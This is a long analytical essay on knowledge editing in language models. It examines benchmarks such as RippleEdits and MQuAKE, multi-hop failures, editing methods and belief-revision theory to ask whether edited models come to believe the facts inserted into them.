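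Two of the RippleEdits findings bear indirectly on the question. The gap between 53.8% and 5.5% depends on whether the edited subject is famous, but a word that had lost part of its meaning should have lost it for obscure subjects too. The subsets contain different relations in different proportions, which may account for some of the gap. The ranking of the criteria also depends on the editing method. On GPT-2 XL, MEND scored higher than ROME on logical generalization (39.1% to 26.5%) but much lower on compositionality I (17.0% to 37.9%). If an inference failed because of its connection with the meaning of a word, it should fail whichever method made the edit.

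Even a breakdown by relation would not settle the matter, because the symmetry question is harder for mechanical reasons. It goes from Nicholas to Prince, the reverse of the edit, and so runs into the reversal curse. It also gives ROME's edited layer the key for Nicholas, whereas a question about Messi's home gives it the key that the edit targeted. A fairer test of "sibling" would keep Prince as the subject, for example by asking whether he is an only child or whether he and Nicholas share a parent.

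Dong and colleagues already have a method for sorting the consequences, although they use it for something else. They extract rules from Wikidata and ask a language model to rate how generally each one holds, from "True" and "Usually True" down to "False". In their examples, the model rates it "True" that a sibling of X is a child of X's father, and only "Usually True" that a place lies on the same continent as its country. They keep both kinds for editing. One could instead score the two groups separately after an edit and compare the failures. Quine would object that the ratings measure only how firmly the model holds each rule. Still, if "True" rules survived edits no better than "Usually True" ones, the idea that the model treats some inferences as part of a word's meaning would have little support.

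Cohen and colleagues also didn't test whether the edited model still treats "sibling" as symmetric for control subjects. They left checks on other subjects to earlier benchmarks, whose specificity scores don't test inferences. A simple test would be to state in the prompt, after the edit to Prince, that Ann Weller's brother is Tom Weller and ask who Tom's siblings are. If the model says "Ann" as it did before the edit, the meaning of "sibling" is intact and the problem is specific to Prince. This is the likely result because ROME's update mostly affects inputs whose keys resemble Prince's, but the RippleEdits scores can't confirm it.

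### Imagining a new sibling

In-context editing did better than any method that changed the weights. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in front of each question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". Averaged across the three subsets, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. On popular facts, LLaMA scored 57.2% on logical generalization with the sentence in the prompt and 22.0% after ROME edits.

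This is good evidence that the unedited models can draw many of these inferences when the premise is in the prompt. A model that is told to imagine Nicholas as Prince's sibling, and then names Prince as Nicholas's sibling, can treat "sibling" as symmetric, at least in that prompt. If the same model fails after an edit to its weights, the reason can't be that it never had the concept. But some of the successes may be copying, because the prompt now contains the answer to many of the questions.

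This result is much weaker evidence that the models believe the new fact. A person told to imagine that whales are fish can conclude that they have gills while still believing that they are mammals. The "Imagine that" prompt calls for the same kind of supposition. It doesn't change the weights, so the new sibling disappears from the models' answers once the prompt is removed. If the models believed the new fact, it should affect their answers even without the prompt.

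Supposition may also explain why models so often abstained under in-context editing. If someone asks us to imagine that Prince had a different mother and then asks us to name his aunts, "unknown" is a reasonable reply. GPT-3 scored only 31.0% on logical generalization for popular facts, well below the much smaller LLaMA, and Cohen and colleagues attributed part of the gap to caution. In samples of 100 such questions, GPT-3 abstained on 49% and LLaMA on 28%. The score therefore understates what GPT-3 could infer. A better comparison would state the new fact as news and ask edited and unedited models the same questions with and without that statement.

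### Why edits spread to the wrong facts

Qin and colleagues looked for a property of the unedited model that predicts where an edit will spread. For each fact, they computed the gradient of the probability of its correct answer, which measures how much a tiny change to each weight would affect that probability. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between two facts' gradients. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

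A first-order approximation shows why this might work. Let g₁ be the gradient for the edited fact and g₂ the gradient for a related fact. If an editor moves the weights by a small step εg₁, the probability of the related answer changes by about ε(g₁·g₂). The edit therefore raises both probabilities when the gradients are similar and barely changes the related one when they are perpendicular, whatever the logical relation between the facts.

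ROME and MEMIT take larger steps in other directions, so the prediction needed testing. On RippleEdits, GradSim correlated with propagation at up to 0.85. Qin and colleagues stress that this doesn't establish causation. They also found that their data fell into two clusters, probably successful and unsuccessful edits. A correlation across two clusters can be high even if it is weak within each.

This kind of spread is far from reasoning, as tests with negation show. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated sentences were very similar, so the edit made "Syria" more likely in both. Someone who always used "not" this way would not understand the word, but a model may ignore "not" in short prompts about anyone. Testing people whose citizenship was not edited would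 show whether the edit played any part. Edits also carried over poorly between languages. When Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a Chinese–English model, in one language and tested it in the other, it did poorly and GradSim was mostly near zero.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both the wanted and unwanted spread of edits. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. A person whose beliefs changed in this way would seem confused about all the facts closely related to the new one.

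They trace part of the problem to the fact that a single matrix has to serve every key. In the notation used for ROME, suppose the edited matrix W′ returns v₁ for the key k₁ and v₂ for the key k₂. Then v₁ − v₂ = W′(k₁ − k₂), so

‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ ‖W′‖ ‖k₁ − k₂‖,

where ‖W′‖ is the most that W′ can stretch any vector. If two keys are 0.1 apart and W′ at most doubles a vector's length, their values can differ by at most 0.2. If only one of two facts with close keys should change, the matrix may therefore be unable to return the right value for both.

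Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) want to remove the spread altogether. Their paper, *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, uses "ripple effect" for damage to other facts. They found that the best editing method they tested severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. To repair the damage, they search a database for the facts that an edit has disturbed most and retrain the model on them, which reduced the effect by 54.75%. Like AlphaEdit's protected sample, though, the database may contain facts that the edit should have changed, such as the old list of Nicholas's siblings.

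### Editing the neighbours too

Other researchers insert an edit's consequences along with the edit itself. Dong and colleagues' program, ChainEdit, uses a stock of rules to find those consequences. If an edit makes Donald Trump the US president, ChainEdit retrieves the rule that the First Lady is the president's spouse, queries the model for the name of Trump's wife, and edits in the new president and the new First Lady as a batch. On Llama-3 8B, this raised MEMIT's score for logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%.

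They also repeated the test with only the questions whose intermediate facts the model already had. With a variant of MEMIT, the extra edits raised logical generalization from 19.5% to 71.0%. The low score without them was therefore not due to missing facts such as Melania Trump's name. Stating the intermediate fact in the prompt raised the score on the full set of questions only from 19.3% to 33.1%.

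Whether the extra edits restore a belief depends on whether the consequences that nobody inserted also change. In ChainEdit, the program applies the rule and the model only supplies a name, so the model could end up with two separate entries, one for the president and one for the First Lady. Dong and colleagues' other scores allow a partial check. For the same variant of MEMIT on the full set of questions, the extra edits raised logical generalization by 42 points, but they raised the score for composed questions, which the program did not target, only from 33.2% to 39.5%. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, the score for composed questions rose by about 9 points. So the extra edits have a small effect beyond the inserted facts, but most of the improvement is in what the program was built to insert.

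Liu and colleagues' method, PropMEND, trains a second network to reshape each update so that the edited model can answer questions about the consequences. They tested it on facts linking invented people to well-known places. For example, they taught the model that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, then asked for the currency of the country of his birth. For relations and places that had appeared in the second network's training, PropMEND reached 76.7% on the one-billion-weight Llama, compared with 38.1% when the facts were in the prompt. When both the relation and the place were new to the second network, PropMEND scored 18.3%, below the 31.7% for the prompt. A much larger second network with more training examples raised the score to 97.8% for relations and places seen in training, but only to 20.9% when both were new. PropMEND seems mostly to learn particular kinds of consequence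 rather than a general ability to work them out.

Huang and colleagues plan an edit and its neighbours together before changing the weights. Their objective rewards the right answer for every fact that should change. It also encourages facts with similar keys to have similar new values, and penalizes changes near the keys of facts that should stay the same. If the planned values still give the wrong answers, the program rejects the edit, as it did for about 4% of requests. On Llama-3 8B, the method reached 72.1% on logical generalization, against 60.5% for AlphaEdit, with every method given the neighbouring facts. It also preserved more of the old facts. Like ChainEdit, though, it relies on outside rules to identify neighbouring facts.

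On Schwitzgebel's account of belief, how a model acquired its dispositions doesn't matter, so each repaired inference moves it closer to believing the new fact. Memorising every consequence separately would, for most purposes, be as good as understanding, but nobody can write them all down. Giving Prince a new brother changes how many siblings he has, who his nephews are and whom a reporter might call for a family story. Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially with the number of rules.

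An experimenter could measure how much the repairs achieve by withholding some rules from the program and then testing whether the model draws the conclusions that follow from them. If it did, the inserted facts would be connected to the model's other information about Prince. Until someone reports that result, a model repaired this way is better described as having had several edits instead of one.

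## Chained questions: the MQuAKE tests

Some consequences of an edit take several steps to work out. *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark of such cases. In its leading example, an editor changes a model's British prime minister to Rishi Sunak and then asks who is married to the British prime minister. To answer correctly with Akshata Murty, the model has to work out who the prime minister is and then recall his wife. Researchers call each step a hop.

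The MQuAKE team built chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, using 37 relations and well-known subjects. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, turned each chain into three differently worded questions. An edited model passes if it answers any of the three correctly. Most tests use 3,000 chains with false edits, a thousand of each length. Another 1,868 chains cover facts that changed in the real world. Some chains need several edits, and in 268 of the four-fact chains all four facts change.

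### Scores before and after editing

GPT-J answered 43.4% of the chained questions correctly before any edit and 7.6% after ROME edits. The edited models usually still answered reworded questions about the edited fact correctly, so they had the new fact in some form but failed to use it to answer the chained questions.

One possible reason is that the model has to find the intermediate answer without writing it down, while predicting the next word. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write down each intermediate answer first, raised ROME's score to 18.1%. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores with written steps by the length of the chain and the number of edits in it. The scores are percentages, and those for the unedited model show how often it gave the old answer.

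| GPT-J, steps written out | All | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 42.8 | 48.9 | 30.7 | 48.9 | 37.0 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 48.5 |
| ROME | 18.1 | 33.8 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| MEMIT | 12.3 | 22.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 20.5 | 9.8 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

The unedited model answered four-hop questions as well as two-hop questions. If it had worked through every step, each extra hop should have added a chance of error, so it probably reached some answers by a shorter route. The edited models did much worse on longer chains, and worst when a chain contained four edits.

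In 2024 the MQuAKE team corrected some errors in its data. On the corrected version, GPT-J scored 40.5% before editing and 7.4% after editing with ROME, close to its scores on the original data. When the model wrote out its reasoning steps, the ROME-edited model came close to the unedited one on two-hop questions (37.3% against 39.5%), but not on three-hop (10.0% against 31.1%) or four-hop questions (7.7% against 52.4%).

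### Keeping the edits outside the model

The MQuAKE team's method, MeLLo, leaves the weights alone and stores the new facts as sentences in an external memory. The model splits a question into simpler ones and answers the first. A search program then finds the stored sentence most similar to that question, and the model checks whether the sentence contradicts its answer. If it does, the model uses the stored fact instead. It then goes on to the next question.

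On GPT-3, MeLLo scored 68.7% with one edited chain at a time and 41.2% when the memory held the edits for all 3,000 chains. On GPT-J it scored only 20.3% and 9.8%, though this was still better than MEMIT's 12.3% and 1.8%. The method needs a model that can break up a question and notice a contradiction. It also depends on the search, which in one case returned a stored sentence about the head of CBS when the question was who runs Twitter. Li, Tian and colleagues object in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* that a small error at one hop can spoil the whole chain in methods of this kind.

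MeLLo resembles a person who looks up a new fact in a notebook before answering, and whose own opinion may not have changed. Its scores, like those from the "Imagine that" prompts in RippleEdits, are therefore evidence about how well a model reasons from facts it is given, not about what an edit does to its beliefs.

### Errors in the benchmark

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and found that it often marked correct answers wrong. Many of the errors come from edits that interfere with one another. For example, one chain changes Helsinki's official language to Black Speech, from Tolkien's novels, while another relies on its still being Finnish. Inserting both edits changes the right answer to the second question, but the benchmark's answer key stays the same. When all 3,000 chains are edited at once, this affects 998 of them, a number that *DeepEdit*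 (2024) had already reported. The audit's larger figures, 67% and 76%, apply only when experimenters edit 100 chains and also score the unedited ones, which the MQuAKE team had not done.

Interference does not affect the drop from 43.4% to 7.6%, because the team edited one chain at a time in that test. But another fault does affect it, because in 672 of the 3,000 chains all three questions leave out part of the chain. For example, one question should ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but asks only which religion Mohler follows. A model that had fully accepted an edit to his employer could correctly give the old answer and be marked wrong. Even if all of ROME's successes were among the other 2,328 chains, it would have scored only 9.8% on them.

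The corrections matter most for methods that were already good. Zhong and colleagues propose GWalk, which stores the new facts as a network of subjects and objects instead of as sentences. With all 3,000 chains edited, fixing the benchmark's errors raised its score on Llama 3.1 8B from 39.6% to 71.5%. MeLLo's score on Vicuna-7B, with 1,000 chains edited, rose only from 14.4% to 14.6%. ROME scored below 1% on three models after 100 or more edited chains, in a version of the benchmark without interference. That score includes questions about unedited facts, so it probably reflects damage to the whole model, as with ROME's 10,000 edits to GPT-J.

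### Why silent chains fail

Unedited models can also fail chained questions even when they answer each step correctly on its own. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for failures such as a model that could name the performer of "Imagine" (John Lennon) and Lennon's spouse (Yoko Ono), but could not complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They studied between 202 and 595 such failures in each of six models, the largest with 70 billion weights. Because they deliberately selected failures, these numbers don't show how common the problem is.

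They also excluded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. If a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it may have linked the song directly to Ono without identifying Lennon. Such shortcuts could explain some of GPT-J's 43.4% on MQuAKE, and they would keep producing the old answer after an edit.

Biran and colleagues tested when a model identifies Lennon by copying a hidden state from the question into another prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. Across models, the state at the last word of "the performer of Imagine" produced the intermediate answer, here Lennon, in 41% to 78% of cases. In LLaMA 3 8B, this answer first appeared around layer 9 of 32 when the model got the whole question right, and around layer 12 when it got it wrong. The model has to look up the second fact in the remaining layers, which may not hold it.

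They tested this explanation by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that it passed through some of the model's layers a second time. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. The criterion was lenient, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to edits. In GPT-J, information about the intermediate answer peaked in layers 15 to 17, and information about the final answer in layers 21 to 24. MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8. Suppose an edit makes Hartford the capital of Spain. The prompt "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is" contains the word "Spain", so the edited layers can return Hartford, and later layers can look up its mayor. The prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" does not contain "Spain". The model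 identifies the country only after the edited layers, and the later layers, which were not edited, still return Madrid.

Their results fit this account. With PMET, a method similar to MEMIT, the model answered 64.3% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. The unedited model had scored 50.6% and 41.7%.

The two questions also differ in whether the text names Spain. When it doesn't, no token gives the edited weights the key that the edit targeted. Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, therefore makes a second edit to deeper layers, using a two-hop prompt like the Barcelona question. On a sample of MQuAKE chains, IFMET scored 28.4%, against 15.9% for PMET. An ordinary one-hop prompt for the deeper layers gave 17.7%, and the two-hop prompt on the early layers gave 15.1%, so the improvement required both the deeper layers and the two-hop prompt.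 But the researchers built the two-hop prompts from MQuAKE's own facts, so the second edit may have inserted chains close to those in the test.

Some results don't fit the layer explanation. Zhong and colleagues edited a Llama 2 model with ROME and scored two-hop questions from RippleEdits according to which hop the edit changed. For popular facts, the score was 37.4% when the edit changed the first hop and 16.2% when it changed the second, as the explanation predicts. For random facts, the score was higher when the edit changed the second hop (49.5%) than the first (35.5%), and for recent facts the scores were about equal. When the edit changes the second hop, its new object is also the answer to the question, so a model that just repeats the edit can answer correctly. That may have hidden the effect of the layers.

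### Lacking a belief and failing to reach it

A woman may know that her cousin teaches at the school on Mill Road and that the school is closed on Friday, and still plan to ring him at work that day. If someone asks her to think it through, she corrects herself, because she already had both beliefs and had not put them together, like Lewis with his beliefs about the street and the railroad. Mrs T could not have worked out that McKinley was dead however long she thought, because she had lost the belief that connects assassination with death.

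The unedited models that fail the "Imagine" question are like the woman. They answer both parts correctly, so the failure is no reason to deny that they believe Lennon performed the song, or to say that they use "spouse" in an odd sense. The same goes for an edited model that fails in the same way. If it succeeds when it writes out the steps, it had the new fact and only failed to use it. The relation words have kept the inferences the question needs, at least if a word's role includes what a speaker would infer in other circumstances, as Block holds. The two-hop scores on the corrected data, where ROME with written steps almost matched the unedited model, suggest that many failures are of this kind.

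But success with written steps is weak evidence of belief. With its steps written out, the Barcelona question becomes "Barcelona is in Spain. The capital of Spain is", and the edit changed how the model completes that second sentence. A model with only a habit of writing "Hartford" after those words would pass. It would also pass when the edited fact is the first step, because once it has written "Hartford", naming the mayor requires only knowledge it had before the edit. These questions don't test anything that follows specifically from being a capital, such as that Spain's parliament probably sits in Hartford. So success with written steps can show that failing without them was no evidence against the belief, but it doesn't show that the model has the belief.

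### Cases where written steps do not help

If access were the only problem, written steps should help most when the edited fact comes last. Writing "Spain" puts the missing name into the text, where the edited layers can use it to retrieve the new fact. Zhang and colleagues' scores for such chains do not fit this prediction. With written steps, GPT-J edited with PMET gave the new answer 11.9% of the time, up from 6.5% without them, and the old answer 43.2% of the time, up from 41.9%.

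These scores count only final answers, so they don't show whether GPT-J wrote the intermediate answer, and it may often have failed to. GPT-J is a weak model for this purpose, since even before editing, written steps raised its score only from 39.6% to 42.8%. An experimenter could settle the matter by taking only the cases where the edited model wrote "Spain" and counting how often it then wrote "Hartford" or "Madrid". If it usually wrote "Madrid", although it says "Hartford" when asked directly, the new fact would depend on the surrounding text, and access could not be the explanation. *PokeMQA* (2023) proposed a measure that would help by counting a chained answer only if every intermediate answer is also correct. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) likewise scores the edited hop, the unedited hop and the whole question separately.

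Long chains are the other main exception. As the number of edits in a chain rose from one to four, ROME's score with written steps fell from about two thirds of the unedited model's to about a twentieth. The drop could have two causes, neither of them a problem of access. Each edited fact is another place where the old answer can return, which would be a failure of the edits, and repeated edits also damage the model's general abilities.

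Writing out reasoning steps can fail to help even when the new fact is in the prompt. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, put the new fact in the prompt and added "Think step by step" after the question. On MQuAKE's false edits, this lowered GPT-J's score from 67.2% to 59.3% and left Vicuna-7B's almost unchanged, at about 20%. When they gave the models five worked examples, the scores rose to 81.7% and 87.3%. The examples came from MQuAKE itself, so the models may have learned the form of the benchmark's questions as well as how to reason through them. Still, the low scores without examples can't be due to a missing fact. A small model that doesn't benefit from writing out its steps may just be bad at it, so its failure is weak evidence about the edit.

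Training can also separate a model's reasoning from its answer. *EtCon* (2025) trains a model further after an edit by rewarding it for the new answer. The paper describes a case from a run without a reward for consistency, in which the model reasoned through the problem, inserted the rewarded answer, and then immediately corrected that answer. The written steps did not lead to the new fact. The model produced it because training rewarded it, and its reasoning apparently still supported something else, as the verbal-habit reading predicts.

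## An invented world with an ideal reasoner

RippleEdits and MQuAKE score an edited model against what their makers thought should follow from each edit. Those judgments can be doubtful, as the question about Prince's mother showed. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that better test questions would only partly help, because nobody has a complete theory of how a reasoner should change its mind. So they built a small invented world where they could calculate the right answer.

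### Editing as belief revision

Editing researchers want a model to accept a new fact and keep its other information consistent with it. Philosophers and computer scientists call this problem belief revision. In *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, Hase, Diab and colleagues judged edits partly by whether the model's beliefs were logically consistent afterwards. In *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, the slides of his thesis defence, Hase explains that they chose the word "belief" because "fact" and "knowledge" are awkward words for information that may be false. He borrows a minimal definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a belief is an informational state separate from any motive.

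The classical theory of belief revision is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences in a formal language and assumes that the reasoner sees all their logical consequences. If a new sentence doesn't conflict with these beliefs, the reasoner adds it. Otherwise, the reasoner gives up whichever beliefs explain least and carry the least information. Suppose someone believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that no building stands in two cities at once. If she then accepts that the tower is in Rome, she has to drop one of these beliefs. The principle about buildings explains far more, so she drops the belief that the tower is in Paris. Cases are rarely this clear, and philosophers have not agreed on a general way to choose.

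*AGM-Bench* tests language models on four of the theory's rules, using 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios. Success requires accepting the new belief, Consistency avoiding contradictions, Inclusion changing as little as possible, and Preservation keeping unrelated beliefs. Seven leading models mostly satisfied Success and Consistency but regularly violated Inclusion and Preservation. When they had to revise several times in a row, they kept beliefs they should have retracted and dropped others that the new evidence did not affect. ROME edits, by contrast, nearly always satisfy Success but often violate Consistency, because they leave the old answers in place beside the new one.

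AGM treats belief as all or nothing, whereas the Bayesian theory gives each belief a degree between 0 and 1, called a credence. When a Bayesian reasoner learns some evidence, her new credence in a claim is the probability she previously gave the claim assuming that evidence. The usual argument for the theory is that reasoners who follow it predict better than others, for example when they bet on future events. Hase and colleagues use the theory as their standard, though they admit it does not always give a clear answer.

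### What the standard leaves open

The journal version of *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* lists 13 open problems, one more than the preprint. Several of them affect how we should interpret a model's failure to draw a conclusion.

The conclusion a reasoner should draw from evidence depends on her background beliefs. Suppose a woman wants to know whether all ravens are black, and every raven she has seen was black. If she has examined every object in the world except one, and the last is a green apple, she can be certain that all ravens are black. If millions of objects remain, she learns almost nothing from the same apple. Two people can therefore reasonably learn different amounts from the same apple because they disagree about how many objects are left. Similarly, an edited model that places Messi in Miami but still places his home in Paris may have background beliefs that make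 this reasonable. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked for such beliefs. Testing the model before the edit reveals some of them.

Many new facts are also compatible with several worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be almost anywhere. David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to our own in which the new fact is true, but it is often unclear which one that is. This is hardest for the most radical edits. If the moon were made of cheese, it is hard to say what else would be true, including whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and called it rock.

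Edits also lack context. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who says so and whether someone moved it, but an editing method usually gets only a prompt and the desired answer. A listener also uses context to work out whether the speaker has surprising news about the tower in Seattle or means something else with the same name. An edit doesn't specify whether the model should change its belief about the tower or what it takes the name to mean.

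It isn't clear whose belief an edit should change, either. Language models learn from text by millions of people who disagree. On one view, a model has no beliefs of its own and simulates those of whatever kind of author a text suggests. An edit doesn't specify an author, so it may affect some simulated speakers and not others. The model could then place the Eiffel Tower in Rome in one passage and in Paris in the next without contradicting itself, just as a novelist can write characters who disagree. This resembles Lewis's picture of separate fragments, except that his fragments all belonged to one believer. On another view, a model is a database, and the people who maintain it are responsible for any inconsistency.

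After training a model on text, developers often train it further on human ratings that reward truthful, consistent answers. This makes the model more like a single agent with its own beliefs, but nobody knows by how much. So when an edit fails to spread, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be reproducing disagreements in its training text.

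Even a model with beliefs of its own may have no way of revising them through its weights. Hase and colleagues ask why a few training steps that make "Cowboy Carter" more likely after "Beyoncé's latest album is" should amount to a rational change of mind about Beyoncé, since those steps are just more training in predicting the next word. The original training text and the human ratings don't change over time, so the model never has to practise replacing an old belief with a new one. However, some evidence suggests that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative than from unreliable ones, so they may have some capacity for weighing evidence that a better editing method could use.

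### Calculating what should follow

Hase and colleagues took 100,000 facts about 47,000 subjects from Wikidata and wrote them in a simple formal language. A typical sentence is "Grace Stone Coates educated at scions". The language has ten relations in five pairs, and within each pair one property makes the other more or less likely. For example, a person's university affects their probable occupation, and their birthplace affects their probable citizenship.

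The researchers deliberately made the corpus noisy. For each fact they wrote ten sentences, of which at least six gave the main answer and the rest could give other answers. They also wrote sentences that call a statement true or false, and sentences that use "not", "and" and "or". The corpus had 204 million tokens. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on it from scratch for about five passes, and the model memorised over 90% of the facts.

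The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian statistical model that learned from the same corpus by counting. Before it sees any sentences, it treats every possible answer as if it had already occurred once. If n sentences out of N give a certain answer for a subject and relation, and there are V possible answers, that answer's probability is

(n + 1) / (N + V).

To find the probability of an occupation, the reasoner considers each university the person might have attended. It multiplies the probability that she went there by the probability of the occupation among people who did, then adds up the results.

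Here is a small example with invented numbers, two universities (Scions and San Salvador) and two occupations (producer and politician). Eight of the ten sentences about Grace's education say Scions and two say San Salvador. Her probability of having attended San Salvador is (2 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for Scions. Suppose that 1 of the 18 recorded occupations of Scions students is politician, and 15 of 18 for San Salvador students. The probability of being a politician is then (1 + 1) / (18 + 2) = 0.1 for someone from Scions and (15 + 1) / (18 + 2) = 0.8 for someone from San Salvador. Grace's own probability of being a politician is

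0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.275,

so she is probably a producer.

Now an edit says that she studied at San Salvador. Hase and colleagues count the edit as many new sentences at once, just enough to raise its probability to at least 0.95. Here that takes 168 sentences, since (2 + 168 + 1) / (10 + 168 + 2) = 0.95. Her probability of being a politician becomes

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.765.

The reasoner now thinks that she is probably a politician, although no new sentence has mentioned her occupation.

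### Grace Stone Coates after the edit

In the experiment, the same edit changed the occupation that the ideal reasoner considered most likely for Grace from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned to complete the edited sentence with "san salvador university", but its answer about her occupation did not change to match.

Hase and colleagues tested 5,000 such cases. They edited the model with a form of LoRA that adds a rank-one matrix to feed-forward layers, which they describe as extremely similar to ROME. The table covers the edits that change the ideal reasoner's answer to a linked question, such as the one about Grace's occupation. Accuracy is the share of cases where the model's answer matches the ideal reasoner's most likely answer. Each error is the average gap between two probabilities that should be equal.

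| Measure | Before edit | After edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited sentence | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy on the linked fact about the same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on the same relation for another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Error for "is true" | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Error for "not" | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Error for "and" | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Error for "or" | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The right answer changed and the model most likely kept its old one, so the fall from 0.97 to 0.01 doesn't mean that editing destroyed the model's knowledge of occupations. When the ideal reasoner's answer stayed the same, the model's answer usually remained right, so accuracy on linked facts across all 5,000 edits fell only from 0.93 to 0.76.

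The figure of 0.01 also depends on how this ideal reasoner works. It predicts Grace's occupation only from where she studied, and counts any sentences about her own occupation towards the totals for her university rather than as evidence about her in particular. A person who had read many times that Grace was a Hollywood producer would not decide that she was a politician just because they learned that she had studied elsewhere. A different Bayesian model could give the sentences about her more weight and keep her old occupation, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can choose among many Bayesian models. Keeping the old answer may therefore have been more reasonable than the score suggests.

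It is also unclear whether the language model learned the link between universities and occupations, because Hase and colleagues do not report testing the unedited model on people whose university was in the corpus but whose occupation was not.

### Probable consequences and rules of logic

The model's failure on occupations cannot be a change of meaning, whatever its cause, and only a strict holist would disagree. Someone can believe that Grace studied at San Salvador and worked as a Hollywood producer and still understand "educated at" and "occupation", because where a person studied only makes an occupation more or less probable.

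The rules for "not", "and" and "or" are much better candidates for meaning-constitutive inferences. A speaker who gives a statement a probability of 0.8 should give its negation 0.2, and one who regularly gives both 0.8 has not understood "not". If the model had followed this rule until it was edited, breaking it afterwards would be evidence that the edit had damaged the word's conceptual role. But the model already broke the rule before editing, with an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.23 afterwards. The errors for "and" and "or" did not change. Hase and colleagues conclude that the model memorised sentences containing these words without learning what the words mean, and suggest that a larger model might learn their meanings.

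Even a perfectly coherent reasoner could have a small error on the scores for "and" and "or". Hase and colleagues calculated the expected probability of "A and B" by multiplying the probabilities of A and B, which is correct only if the two are independent. This was usually a reasonable assumption because they paired each edited sentence with a randomly chosen one.

Editing clearly made a difference on only one logical test, the one for "is true". The probability that the model completes "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with "san salvador university" should match the probability that it calls the completed sentence true. Editing widened the average gap between such probabilities from 0.38 to 0.53. In Grace's case, the model produced the new sentence but did not come to call it true. The gap also grew, from 0.33 to 0.54, when Hase and colleagues looked only at edits that corrected something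 the model had learned wrongly from its corpus, so the mismatch did not arise because the new sentences were false.

The verbal-habit reading predicts this result, because a habit of writing a sentence need not affect whether one calls it true. But the evidence is limited, because the gap was already large before any edit. The model may store "Grace studied at San Salvador" and "it is true that Grace studied at San Salvador" as separate entries, as models seem to do with a fact and its reverse. If so, the edit changed only one entry, and the result is little evidence about whether a model that does connect them would acquire a belief.

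### Which models ought to be coherent

Falling short of an ideal reasoner counts against a model only if the model ought to reason that way. In a companion paper by four of the same five researchers, *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others. In their terms, a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she fails to meet a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because the standard doesn't apply to it.

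Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. This is not true of other mental states that represent the world, such as imagining being the head chef of a French restaurant. If a model is trained only to predict text, a simple but false picture of the world is not defective when it helps the model predict its training text. They conclude that such a model has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. The training text also contradicts itself, so a model that reproduces it faithfully should be inconsistent, whereas people learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

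Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states may acquire truth as a goal and so become beliefs. Connecting a model to the world through a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues note that human ratings reward whatever the raters think is true, whether or not it is.

One can challenge the argument that only states that aim at truth are beliefs. An oven's purpose is to cook food, but its thermometer is still faulty if it gives the wrong temperature. Similarly, part of a language model might have the job of representing geography accurately, even though the whole model's job is to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that oven makers choose thermometers for their accuracy, whereas training keeps any internal state that improves prediction, accurate or not.

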